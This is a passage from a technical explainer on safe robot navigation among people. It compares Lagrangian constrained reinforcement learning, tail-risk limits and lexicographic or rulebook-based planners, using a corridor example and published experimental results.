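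This loop can be traced in a simplified version of the corridor, where the robot always chooses the plan with the lowest value of time + λ × intrusion, λ starts at 0, and η = 0.1. The robot first chooses A, whose intrusion is 2 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 each round. After five rounds λ reaches 1.0 and the robot switches to C. Its intrusion is now 4 below the limit, so λ drops to 0.6 and the robot goes back to A. From then on it repeats A, A, C. Averaged over the whole of training, the robot's choices match the best random policy, but the policy that exists when training stops is either A, which breaks the limit, or C, which is needlessly slow.

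Neural policies include some randomness, but rarely in a useful form. Many draw each action from a bell curve around a preferred action. A bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot represent an even choice between passing on the left and passing on the right, and its centre might send the robot straight at the person. The randomness is also there mainly to help the robot explore. Yao and colleagues add it in training and remove it for testing and for the real robot. A robot that kept choosing at random would be harder for people to predict, which is itself a social drawback.

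### Compared with a fixed penalty

Leaving out step 6 and keeping λ constant gives an ordinary penalty in the reward. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained CrowdNav++, a well-known crowd navigation policy, this way in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*. Their robot gets 10 points for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision, and 2 for each metre of progress. If its current path overlaps a position where somebody is likely to be k steps later, it loses 20/2ᵏ points, which is 10 for one step ahead and about 0.6 for five.

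Like other weights, these numbers set the penalty for intrusion but don't fix how much intrusion occurs. In the corridor, even the ideal weight of exactly 5/6 gives A, C and every mixture of the two the same score, so the reward doesn't determine how often the robot should choose each.

An exact penalty can work here too, if it applies to the amount by which the *average* cost exceeds the limit. The training program has to calculate this excess over many episodes, because the average can't be measured from a single step. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) state in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the usual condition, a coefficient at least as large as the best multiplier, is enough. In the corridor, any coefficient above 5/6 leads to the 11.7 s mixture.

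However, the claim is too strong for the proposed penalty, which also gives the robot a small bonus for staying below the limit, to discourage it from operating close to it. With a coefficient of 2 and the formula's standard setting, the average intrusion in the corridor would settle at 3.1 instead of 4, and the average time would be 12.4 s. The extra margin may well be useful, but this is no longer the solution to the constrained problem.

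Adjustable multipliers are most attractive when a task has many requirements. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) taught a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up using constraints alone, with the reward set to zero. The constraints covered the final pose, falling, contact between body and floor, the speed of the legs and the final tilt, and the multipliers acted as automatically tuned weights. The robot learned to stand in simulation and then stood in reality without further training, whereas five hand-made rewards all failed. Those rewards contained only a pose term and a penalty for falling, so their failure is weaker evidence against rewards than it looks. Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that every possible reward would have failed.

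### Limits on the worst trips and on every step

A designer who objects to the mixture of A and C can limit the bad trips instead of the average one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst trips, for example the worst 5%. For a total cost C and a level β, such as 0.95, the formula is

CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / (1 − β)

The best z is the cost that separates the worst 5% of trips from the rest. The second term adds the average amount by which the costs of the worst trips exceed z.

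When the robot chooses A on two thirds of its trips, the worst 5% of trips all use A, so the CVaR is 6. If it mixes only A and C, it can choose A on at most one trip in 30 to bring the CVaR down to 4, and its average time is then 14.8 s. Always choosing B takes 13 s and also has a CVaR of 4. A CVaR limit of 4 therefore makes always choosing B the best policy again, even though random policies are allowed.

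Under the strictest limit, the robot must never be in an unsafe state. Wagner and colleagues express this by requiring the probability of any positive cost during a trip to be zero. Because costs cannot be negative, this is the same as requiring an average total cost of zero, but average and per-step limits are not equivalent at any other value.

| Limit on the corridor robot | Best policy | Average time | Largest intrusion |
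|---|---|---|---|
| Average intrusion at most 4 | A on ⅔ of trips, C on ⅓ | 11.7 s | 6 |
| Average over the worst 5% at most 4 | always B | 13 s | 4 |
| Every trip at most 4 | always B | 13 s | 4 |
| No intrusion on any step | always C | 15 s | 0 |

Designers can also constrain a robot at a single moment. Ishihara and colleagues constrain their robot's pose only on the last step, because they do not mind how it looks on the way up. Designers could similarly limit how close a delivery robot stops to the customer without constraining the rest of its route.

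### A limit on intrusion in a simulated crowd

Yao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of an average limit for robots among people. In their simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has 50 s to cross a crowd of 20 people who avoid one another but ignore the robot. Liu and colleagues chose the same arrangement so that the robot could not learn to barge through and rely on people to give way.

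Yao and colleagues trained one policy among people who avoided the robot and another among people who ignored it. In tests among people who did not avoid the robot, the first policy collided in 49.5% of episodes and the second in 2.9%. When people made way, the second policy collided in only 0.1% of episodes.

The cost on each step is the depth of the robot's worst intrusion into a set of circles, multiplied by 2.5. One circle surrounds each person's current position and extends 0.25 m beyond the distance at which robot and person would touch. Two more surround the positions that a prediction program predicts for the person on the next two steps. A technique called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radii of these two circles according to past prediction errors. A radius grows by 0.9 of a set amount when the person turns up outside the circle and shrinks by 0.1 of that amount when the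 person turns up inside, so the changes balance when about 90% of positions fall inside. The program runs three versions of this technique with different step sizes and favours whichever has been most accurate.

In *SoNIC*, an earlier version of the work, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that limiting accumulated intrusion worked much better than the more obvious choice of limiting collisions directly. They explain that a collision produces a cost only at the end of an episode, which gives the robot little information about what led to it. Intrusion costs arrive earlier and far more often.

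The table gives results for the crowd used in training, with 1,250 test episodes for each trained policy. Results for the learned methods are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Collisions | Time spent intruding | Time per successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force (rule-based) | 21.4% | 3.8% | 30.2 s |
| ORCA (rule-based) | 27.5% | 1.1% | 22.8 s |
| MPC with uncertainty in its cost | 25.5% | 11.9% | 19.1 s |
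| SafeCrowdNav | 10.9% | 14.1% | 13.1 s |
| CrowdNav++ | 13.8% | 6.6% | 15.0 s |
| No limit, no uncertainty estimates | 7.3% | 10.6% | 12.9 s |
| No limit, with uncertainty estimates | 5.92% | 8.81% | 13.35 s |
| Limit on intrusion | 2.93% | 2.72% | 17.54 s |

The social force planner also ran out of time in 63% of episodes. The planners in the last two rows use the same network and the same information about people, but only one was trained with the intrusion limit. With the limit, collisions halved, intrusion fell by more than two thirds, and trips took about 4 s longer.

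This comparison cannot separate the effect of a constraint from that of a penalty. The published reward has the same terms for success, collisions and progress as that of CrowdNav++, but no intrusion penalty, so the robot trained without the limit had no reason to avoid intruding except that intrusions sometimes end in collisions. The experiment shows that a robot intrudes less when training discourages intrusion. Showing that the constraint itself helped would require training the same network with the same intrusion cost at several fixed weights and comparing the results.

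CrowdNav++ comes closest to such a test because it has a fixed penalty on intrusion. It intruded more than the constrained policy and less than the two policies with no intrusion term. But it collided almost twice as often as the policy with neither a limit nor uncertainty estimates, which suggests that other differences in training affected its results.

### Changing the limit

A limit on an average is useful as an adjustable setting, even if it has no special advantage as a constraint. The same team trained the policy once at each of five limits and found a fairly smooth trade-off.

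| Cost limit | Collisions | Time spent intruding | Time per successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.80% | 2.73% | 18.52 s |
| 0.6 | 3.04% | 3.59% | 16.16 s |
| 0.8 | 5.44% | 5.61% | 13.60 s |
| 1.0 | 5.68% | 6.62% | 13.53 s |
| 1.2 | 6.24% | 7.31% | 12.97 s |

A limit of 0.4 means that the deepest intrusions at each step may total up to 0.16 m over an average trip, for instance one step that is 16 cm too close. During training, the average cost settled near whichever limit Yao and colleagues had set, without anyone having to guess a weight.

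They recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges, but their figures make a good case for 0.6 instead. Compared with 0.4, it saves 2.4 s per trip, and the difference in collisions is three episodes out of 1,250, well within chance. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about as much time again but adds 30 collisions. Each limit had only one training run, so the exact limit at which collisions jump may not be reliable. At the loosest limit, the robot behaves almost like the policy trained with no limit at all.

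All of these policies, even the strictest, still collide in several trips out of a hundred. The limit applies to intrusion averaged over trips, so a policy can meet it while a few trips go badly wrong.

### When the crowd changes

Yao and colleagues also tested the policies in three crowds that moved differently from the one in training. In the first, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s, twice the normal maximum. In the second, everyone followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, people walked in tight groups. Each cell gives the collision rate, followed by the share of time spent intruding.

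| Crowd | CrowdNav++ | No limit, with uncertainty estimates | Limit on intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 13.8%, 6.6% | 5.9%, 8.8% | 2.9%, 2.7% |
| Some people rushing | 26.7%, 12.4% | 23.0%, 15.8% | 12.8%, 6.8% |
| Social force pedestrians | 7.5%, 6.5% | 2.6%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 2.7% |
| Groups | 18.1%, 9.1% | 16.9%, 12.7% | 5.7%, 3.6% |

The constrained policy did best in every crowd, but with rushing pedestrians its intrusion time rose to two and a half times the training level, and it collided in one trip out of eight. The multiplier is adjusted only during training, so it could not correct for this. The circles around people still adapt while the robot drives, growing when someone moves unpredictably, but the policy has to respond to them correctly in situations it never encountered in training.

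The team also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace, where it handled both sparse and dense groups of people. They did not retrain the policy and only clipped and smoothed its commands.

### Using the worst trips to set the price

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, October 2026) extended this method, in part by replacing the circles around predicted positions with ellipses. Prediction errors tend to be larger in some directions than in others. Someone crossing the robot's path may be further along than expected but is unlikely to be far off to one side. A circle has to grow in all directions to cover such errors, so it blocks floor that is probably free. The ellipses took up 60% less area on average and still contained people's actual positions more often. In a stream of people crossing the robot's route,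 the ellipses covered 81% of positions one step ahead and the circles covered 77%, both short of the 90% target.

Li and colleagues also change how the multiplier is updated. They compare the limit with the average cost over the worst 5% of recent episodes, rather than the average over all of them. They also replace the simple update in step 6 with a controller that responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and how quickly the excess is growing.

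The tail affects only the size of the multiplier. The policy update still uses the ordinary cost advantage, so it lowers cost in general without singling out the actions that lead to the worst trips. In the corridor, B is the best policy under a tail limit of 4, but a robot that minimises time + λ × intrusion would not choose B at any value of λ. It would choose A, switch to C as λ rose because A's tail cost was too high, and eventually switch back to A.

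The limit is also looser than "tail risk" might suggest, because an episode can end in a collision and still be within it. The cost of one step is at most 3, even for a collision, while the limit for the worst 5% of episodes is a total cost of 8.

Li and colleagues compared their policy with Yao and colleagues' policy in the same kind of simulated crowd. They tested the crossing stream, two streams that merge into one, and a crowd in which three quarters of the people speed up partway through. Each table cell gives collisions, time spent intruding, and time per successful trip.

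| Crowd | Average cost sets λ, circles | Worst 5% sets λ, ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.7%, 3.1%, 17.5 s | 2.2%, 4.3%, 17.0 s |
| Crossing stream | 26.8%, 7.6%, 18.8 s | 21.4%, 7.9%, 17.4 s |
| Merging streams | 19.9%, 4.3%, 31.7 s | 13.3%, 6.1%, 27.2 s |
| People speeding up | 30.1%, 3.9%, 17.8 s | 24.3%, 5.6%, 17.0 s |

In all four crowds, the new policy collided less and was faster, but it spent more time intruding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and attribute it to an objective that puts hard collision risk ahead of clearance. Their cost is zero whenever the robot is more than 0.25 m from everyone and outside the uncertainty regions, so it requires very little personal space. The older method may be better for comfort.

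A version with circles and the new training method helps to separate the effects of the two changes. It collided in 25.5% of episodes in the crossing stream, 15.2% in the merging streams and 25.1% when people sped up. The ellipses therefore account for most of the gain in the crossing stream, and the training method for most of the gain in the other two scenarios. It is unclear how much of the training method's gain comes from the tail, because the method also uses a different cost formula and a different controller for λ. Training a policy with the average cost driving λ and everything else the same would have shown how much the tail contributes.

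### When the price reacts too slowly

The multiplier changes only after the average cost has gone over the limit, and it may need many updates to reach a useful level. By then the policy may have become quite unsafe. The multiplier then tends to overshoot, which makes the policy too cautious, and the cycle starts again. Belouadah and colleagues try to shorten this delay with an extra term that applies only while the policy is over the limit. The price that the policy faces becomes

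λ + α × (excess cost) / (steepness of the cost)²

The steepness measures how much a small change to the network's parameters affects the average cost, and α sets the strength of the correction. Where the cost is steep, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot, but a flat cost requires a larger correction. The term is zero once the policy meets the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

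The CSPO experiments used nine simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with hazards or speed limits, and allowed an average cost of 25 per episode. On PointGoal, in which a simple robot drives to targets past hazards, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while the standard Lagrangian version of PPO earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. Its results on the walking and running tasks were less consistent. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it earned about 2,000, while the existing method FOCOPS earned about 2,900 and also met the limit. A cost of 24 per episode is still far from no violations. CSPO brings a policy back within its cost limit more quickly, but the designer still has to decide whether to allow any cost at all.

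*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) avoids the delay by calculating the weights directly from how close the robot is to its limits. If a walking robot's tilt is at half its limit, the weight on forward speed is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and the remaining 0.25 goes to the tilt penalty. At the limit, speed has no weight. The calculation uses a cautious estimate of the tilt that allows for random variation. In simulation, a 60 kg four-legged robot learned to walk with almost no violations of a tilt limit of 0.2 radians, about 11°. A physical robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour and never fell.

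In the same simulations, a fixed penalty, chosen by searching over possible values, also kept the robot within its limits almost throughout training, while several methods with adaptive weights did not. The robot walked faster with the new method, which also needed less tuning. For a robot that learns entirely in simulation, violations during training do no harm, so a carefully chosen fixed penalty may be enough.

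### Aiming for no violations at all

The Lagrangian method breaks down when the limit is set to zero to prohibit collisions. The average cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier in step 6 can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A small value may leave the robot unsafe for a long time, while a large one makes it permanently overcautious.

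Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older alternative, has no such penalty weight. It considers only policies close to the current one and picks the most rewarding among those that meet the cost limit. If none of them does, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible. Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show how this can keep a robot from learning its task. The robot has to go through a busy doorway to reach its goal and does not yet know how to behave there. Going to the doorway less often reduces the cost faster than learning to pass through safely, so the robot learns to avoid the doorway and does not reach its goal.

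Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires a smaller cost reduction on each update. It calculates one step that would reduce cost the most and another that would increase reward the most, then blends them, using just enough of the first to achieve 75% of the greatest possible cost reduction. This leaves room to increase the reward, so the robot can keep visiting the doorway while it learns. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost, and to the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version relies on noisy estimates and has no such guarantee.

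They compared it with ten other methods, each given a cost limit of zero, on difficult versions of Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table shows three of the methods. Each cell gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward with episodes that had a violation counted as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO with a multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 |
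| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 59%, −0.29 | 77%, −1.2 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 45%, 1.2 | 82%, −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 58%, 510 | 100%, 880 |

SB-TRPO usually balanced reward and safety best. CPO was safer on the two Goal tasks, but its rewards there were negative, meaning it largely failed at them. When Wagner and colleagues loosened the cost limit to 15 for the other methods, those methods became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

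On Point Goal, a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still included a violation, and no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Violations become rare as training goes on, which leaves the algorithm with few examples to learn from, and random variation between batches hides small improvements. Wagner and colleagues therefore recommend additional safeguards while the robot is in use. A barrier filter could be one such safeguard for a robot among people.

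## Lexicographic objectives

A lexicographic objective requires only a ranking of goals, so a designer who is sure that comfort matters more than speed can use one without knowing what limit to set on intrusion or how heavily to penalize it. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.

### The order and the standard method

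Suppose each plan has costs c₁, c₂, …, c_N, listed from most to least important. To compare two plans, the planner finds the first cost on which they differ. The plan with the lower value of that cost is better, whatever the remaining costs are.

The standard way to find the best plan, called the preemptive method, solves one problem per cost:

1. Minimise c₁ and record its lowest value, c₁*.
2. Minimise c₂ among the plans with c₁ = c₁*, and record c₂*.
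3. Minimise c₃ among the plans with c₁ = c₁* and c₂ = c₂*, and so on down the ranking.

Each step after the first has hard constraints, but the planner works out the limits itself.

If intrusion ranks first in the corridor, the robot takes plan C, the only plan with no intrusion. Travel time is not compared, so the robot would still take C if the detour lasted ten minutes. A weighted sum would choose a ten-minute detour only if its weight on intrusion exceeded 146.75 s per unit. If time ranks first, the robot takes plan A. Neither ranking selects plan B, because it has neither the least intrusion nor the shortest travel time.

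With a tolerance of 4, the planner instead keeps every plan whose intrusion is within 4 of the lowest available, then picks the fastest. The lowest intrusion is 0, so B and C remain and the robot takes B. A hard limit of 4 gives the same result here, but the tolerance is measured from the lowest available intrusion. If a second person raises that minimum to 5, no plan meets the hard limit, while the tolerance accepts intrusions up to 9.

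Because of this flexibility, closing a route that the robot was not going to use can change which route it takes. If someone closes the detour, the lowest remaining intrusion is B's 4, so the tolerance now accepts anything up to 8. The robot then switches from B to A and drives straight past the person.

### Why continuous costs need a tolerance

The corridor plans have whole-number costs, but most real costs vary continuously. As Razzaq and colleagues point out, two randomly sampled trajectories then almost never have exactly the same cost, so the first cost alone almost always decides a strict ranking. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan with costs of 3.005 and 100, which beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2.

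In the earlier passing example, a robot in an open hall that passes y metres from the person causes discomfort e^(−y²) and adds y²/5 seconds. With discomfort ranked first, the robot swerves as far as the hall allows, because every extra centimetre reduces discomfort slightly. Going from 3 m to 4 m takes another 1.4 s and reduces discomfort by about 0.0001. With a discomfort tolerance of 0.05, the robot passes at about 1.73 m and loses 0.6 s.

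The planner has to measure the tolerance from the best plan, as Razzaq and colleagues do, rather than between pairs of plans. If it treated any two corridor plans as tied on intrusion when they differed by 4 or less, A would beat B on time, B would beat C on time, and C would beat A on intrusion. This cycle would leave no best plan.

Tolerances cause further trouble with three or more costs. Suppose the ranking is collision risk, intrusion, then time, with a tolerance of 1 on each of the first two:

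| Plan | Risk | Intrusion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 5 | 12 s |
| X | 0.5 | 0 | 60 s |

A strict ranking selects L. With the tolerance, X remains an option after the comparison on risk, and L is then eliminated because its intrusion exceeds X's by more than 1. The robot takes X, however slow it is. Razzaq and colleagues therefore guarantee a result close to the strict optimum only when there are two costs. Their objection is sound if the tolerance is meant only to approximate the strict ranking. But a designer who considers the two risks equivalent would want X, since intrusion ranks above time.

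Another option is to choose costs that often tie exactly. Shan and Englot (2019), in *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning*, adapted a standard shortest-path search to compare routes lexicographically. In their main example, the top cost is the distance a robot travels in view of a threat. This cost is zero wherever the robot is out of sight, so many routes tie, and the planner picks the shortest of them. For the corridor robot, the top cost could be intrusion above 4. B and C then tie at zero, and B wins on time. B also wins if someone closes the detour, because A's intrusion exceeds 4 by 2.

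Shan and Englot also mention a relaxed method that lets a higher-priority cost worsen by a small percentage. That would not help in the original corridor, where the lowest intrusion is zero, so any percentage of it is also zero.

### Why no single score gives the same order

Razzaq and colleagues prove that when costs are continuous, no formula can turn the ranking into one number for an ordinary planner to use, even if the formula is far more complicated than a weighted sum. For the corridor robot, the proof goes as follows.

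If intrusion can take any real value in a range, no single real-valued score can rank plans first by intrusion and then by duration. Suppose such a score existed, with lower scores for better plans. At every level of intrusion, a 20 s plan would score higher than a 10 s plan, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels could not overlap, because every plan with less intrusion must score below every plan with more. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every level of intrusion could be assigned its own fraction. This is impossible, because all the fractions can be listed in a sequence, but the real numbers in a range cannot.

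The theorem rules out a score that gets every possible comparison right, but for any finite list of plans, some weight is large enough to match the strict ranking. In the original corridor, any weight above 5/6 selects C, as the strict ranking does. The weight needed depends on the list. If one plan has 0.001 less intrusion than another and takes 10 s longer, the weight has to be above 10,000 to rank the first plan higher.

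Fixed weights do work for whole-number costs with a known maximum M. Razzaq and colleagues multiply the last cost by 1, the one above it by M + 1, the next by (M + 1)², and so on. One unit of a higher cost then outweighs any possible difference in the costs below it. No cost in the corridor exceeds 15, so the score is

score = 16 × intrusion + travel time

Plan A scores 106, B scores 77 and C scores 15. However, the maximum has to be correct. If the detour took 600 s and the designer kept the multiplier of 16, C would score 600 and the robot would take B.

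### Two small weights that failed

Many designers would try to imitate a ranking by giving the less important cost a small weight. Razzaq and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot whose first priority was to keep as far as possible from obstacles and whose second was to take a short path. They ran each planner 100 times.

In their first case study, an ordinary planner considered only clearance and had 10 s to plan. It reliably found the best clearance, but its path lengths varied widely. The tightest point on the route determines the clearance, so the robot could take detours elsewhere without affecting it. A lexicographic planner with a small tolerance found paths with equal clearance that were consistently close to the shortest.

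In the second case study, the robot could take an upper corridor with slightly more clearance or a shorter lower one. Clearance ranked above path length. With a weight of 1 on clearance and 0.01 on path length, path lengths still varied widely after 30 s of planning. With 0.05 on path length, the weighted planner wrongly favoured the lower corridor. The lexicographic planner consistently chose the upper corridor and kept the path short.

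Razzaq and colleagues conclude that no fixed weights reliably give the lexicographic result. The theory supports this conclusion, but they tested only two weights in this experiment, and a weight between 0.01 and 0.05 might have worked on this map. The designer would still have to find that weight, and a map with a larger or smaller difference in clearance could need a different one.

Shan and Englot saw similar sensitivity to the weights. They gave exposure to the threat a weight of 0.8, 0.9 or 1 and gave the remainder to distance. For one start and goal, a weight of 0.9 found the same path as the lexicographic search. For another, neither 0.8 nor 0.9 found the path with the least exposure. A weight of 1 always found the path with the least exposure, but distance then had no weight, so detours outside the threat's view were not penalized.

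### When the step-by-step method gets stuck

The preemptive method can also go wrong if its solver improves a plan by small changes. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on either side without disturbing anyone, but the right side is faster. The solver first minimises intrusion, without regard to time, and happens to settle on the left. When it then minimises time, it cannot move the path gradually to the right, because the paths in between hit the pillar.

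Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, keep all the objectives in one weighted sum and gradually shrink the weights of the less important ones while the solver runs. Every objective influences the general shape of the plan early on, but the top objective dominates by the end. The speed at which the weights shrink affects the result. In a small test problem with two equally good valleys for the top objective, the slowest schedule reached the lexicographic optimum from all 10,000 starting points, while the fastest reached it from only 2.5%.

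In simulated driving, the new method and the preemptive one tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, but in two of the others the preemptive planner left the road and stopped. In a further test, another vehicle cut in and braked to join a traffic jam. Under the ranking, moving into the free lane was better, because arriving on time ranked above staying in lane. The new method changed lanes in 14 of 15 variants, and the preemptive planner stayed behind the jam in all 15.

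The new method did better by the ranking in 13 of the 15 variants. In the other two, it briefly broke the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. On average, it also violated each of the three highest-ranked rules, including collision avoidance, more than the preemptive planner did. If those rules have absolute priority, the 13 wins are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Rulebooks

With a complete ranking, the designer may have to rank some requirements without a good reason. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a more flexible form for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that measures how badly a plan breaks a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*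 (2021) lists the possible relations between two rules: one ranks above the other, they have equal rank, or they are incomparable.

Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less. With a complete ranking, this is the lexicographic order. With no ranking, x must do at least as well as y on every rule, which is the comparison that defines the Pareto front. If the corridor robot's rulebook leaves intrusion and time unranked, the robot cannot use it to choose between A, B and C.

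Censi and colleagues illustrate a partial ranking with a car that comes up behind an obstacle. The car can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle above both clearance and lane keeping, and path length last. Squeezing past and crossing the boundary are therefore both better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. If a designer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past, while the opposite ranking makes it cross the boundary. The two rankings produced these manoeuvres in tests of nuTonomy's planner.

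Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can rank two unranked rules, add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank into one without overturning any of the rulebook's existing strict preferences. The merge can be a weighted sum, so a rulebook can rank safety above everything else and still trade comfort against speed at a fixed rate.

Rules can cover social preferences as well as the law. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explicitly allows rules for comfort, efficiency and user preferences. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, has a rule against hitting pedestrians and cyclists and measures violations by kinetic energy. Another of its rules requires the car to slow down if it is approaching a pedestrian too fast and is predicted to come close. The second rule would also make sense for a delivery robot.

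### Breaking the least important rules

A robot can still plan when it cannot obey every rule, provided the rules measure how badly each plan violates them. Minimum-violation planning chooses the plan whose violations are lowest in the lexicographic order. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, because a car with only bad options still has to choose one.

How the designer measures a violation matters a great deal. If a speeding rule scores any speeding as 1 and none as 0, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly gets no better score for slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car speeds, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess over the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to them, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes.

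Halder and colleagues built a lexicographic planner that avoids the series of optimisation problems that the preemptive method solves. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks a car's lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The planner sorts each violation into numbered levels, a step called quantisation. Collision has levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane keeping 0 to 3.

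If the levels are whole numbers, the planner can combine them into a single score that preserves the priority order exactly. It writes each level in binary, using one digit for collision, three for progress and two for lane keeping, then joins the digits by bit-shifting, which places those of more important rules further to the left.

| Trajectory | Levels (collision, progress, lane) | Binary | Score |
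|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0, 1, 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0, 1, 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0, 1, 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in lane with little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1, 4, 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The car passes the vehicle and returns to its lane. Without quantisation, the trajectory that gets furthest would win on progress, even though its lead is small and it never returns to the lane. Quantisation therefore acts as a tolerance. Fixed levels cannot produce the circular comparisons described earlier, but their boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. If the corridor robot's lowest level covers intrusion up to 4, an intrusion of 3.99 ties with 0, but 4.01 does not.

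The full planner has 12 rules, including giving way to ambulances, keeping to the speed limit and arriving on schedule. The top two are either met or broken, and the other ten have 32 levels each. The score takes 52 bits, which fit in a 64-bit integer. In a 32-bit floating-point number, rounding could erase the levels of the lower rules, as it can with very large weights.

The score jumps from one level to the next, so it has no useful slope for a solver to follow. Halder and colleagues sample many trajectories, favour the ones with low scores, and repeat this 20 times, narrowing the range as they go. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, their planner took 0.38 s on average. The preemptive method with the same solver took 4.9 s and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. When it did find one, the two methods' plans were almost equally good.

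The failure rate reflects this version of the preemptive method more than lexicographic planning in general. The best plan from one step always satisfies the limits for the next, so a solution exists at every step. Halder and colleagues enforced the limits by discarding samples that broke them, and the solver probably often had no samples left. A version that kept the best plan from the previous step could not have failed in this way, although it would still have had to solve 12 problems.

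Even 0.38 s is too slow for their own set-up, where the car replans every 0.2 s. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave up exact priority for speed. They sort driving rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and penalise squared violations, with weights that differ by orders of magnitude between tiers. Their planner runs ten times a second and typically takes 28 ms. They acknowledge that the weights favour the ranking without enforcing it. A large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a small violation in a higher one, and collision avoidance is itself a soft constraint.

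Because these planners break rules deliberately, Halder and colleagues recommend using theirs only when an ordinary planner cannot satisfy every rule. A human operator or a verification program should then review the plan, and the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if the plan is rejected.

### Rankings in learned policies

Reinforcement learning can also use ranked objectives. One approach trains a separate critic for each objective. In each state, the robot keeps the actions that the first critic rates within a tolerance of the best, and chooses among them with the next critic. The tolerance is essential because two learned estimates almost never tie. It also applies at every step, so small losses can accumulate. If the tolerance lets each action exceed the lowest expected intrusion by up to 0.1, a trip of 100 steps can exceed it by as much as 10.

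Another approach trains the policy on the first objective until it stops improving, then on the second, with a constraint that keeps the first near its best level. A Lagrange multiplier can enforce that constraint. The idealised version of Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO also has a lexicographic aim, ranking low cost above high reward.

### Objections to strict rankings

Lower objectives in a lexicographic ranking affect the choice of plan only when plans tie on the higher ones, so the frequent criticism that they hardly count is true to the extent that ties are rare. If most rules measure violations and the robot has plenty of room, many plans score zero on the higher rules and the lower ones determine the choice. In a dense crowd, where almost every plan intrudes on somebody, ties are rare and a low-ranked objective such as speed may have no influence. Quantisation and tolerances restore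 some of that influence, but the designer then has to choose their size, and a ranking was supposed to avoid such numbers. Each number is at least in the units of a single objective, so a designer can decide that 5 cm of personal space is negligible without deciding how many seconds it is worth.

Lexicographic ordering can also accept an enormous loss in a lower objective for a tiny gain in a higher one, as with the ten-minute detour. A tolerance does not fully solve this, because the robot still takes the detour, however long, if no other plan's intrusion is within the tolerance. A better remedy is to split travel time into two objectives. The designer could put "arrive within 60 s" first, intrusion second and travel time third. If the detour takes 15 s, all three plans arrive in time and the robot takes C. If it takes ten minutes, only A and B arrive in time and the robot takes B. Absolute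 priority is still easier to defend for avoiding injury than for comfort, and even for injury it becomes awkward when every plan carries some small risk.

Somebody also has to choose the ranking, which can be a serious ethical decision even when the list looks simple. In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. The test compared two rulebooks that both put collisions at the top. The first treated all collisions alike, so the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. The second ranked collisions that were the car's own fault higher, putting legal blame above the force of the crash, so the car stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster.

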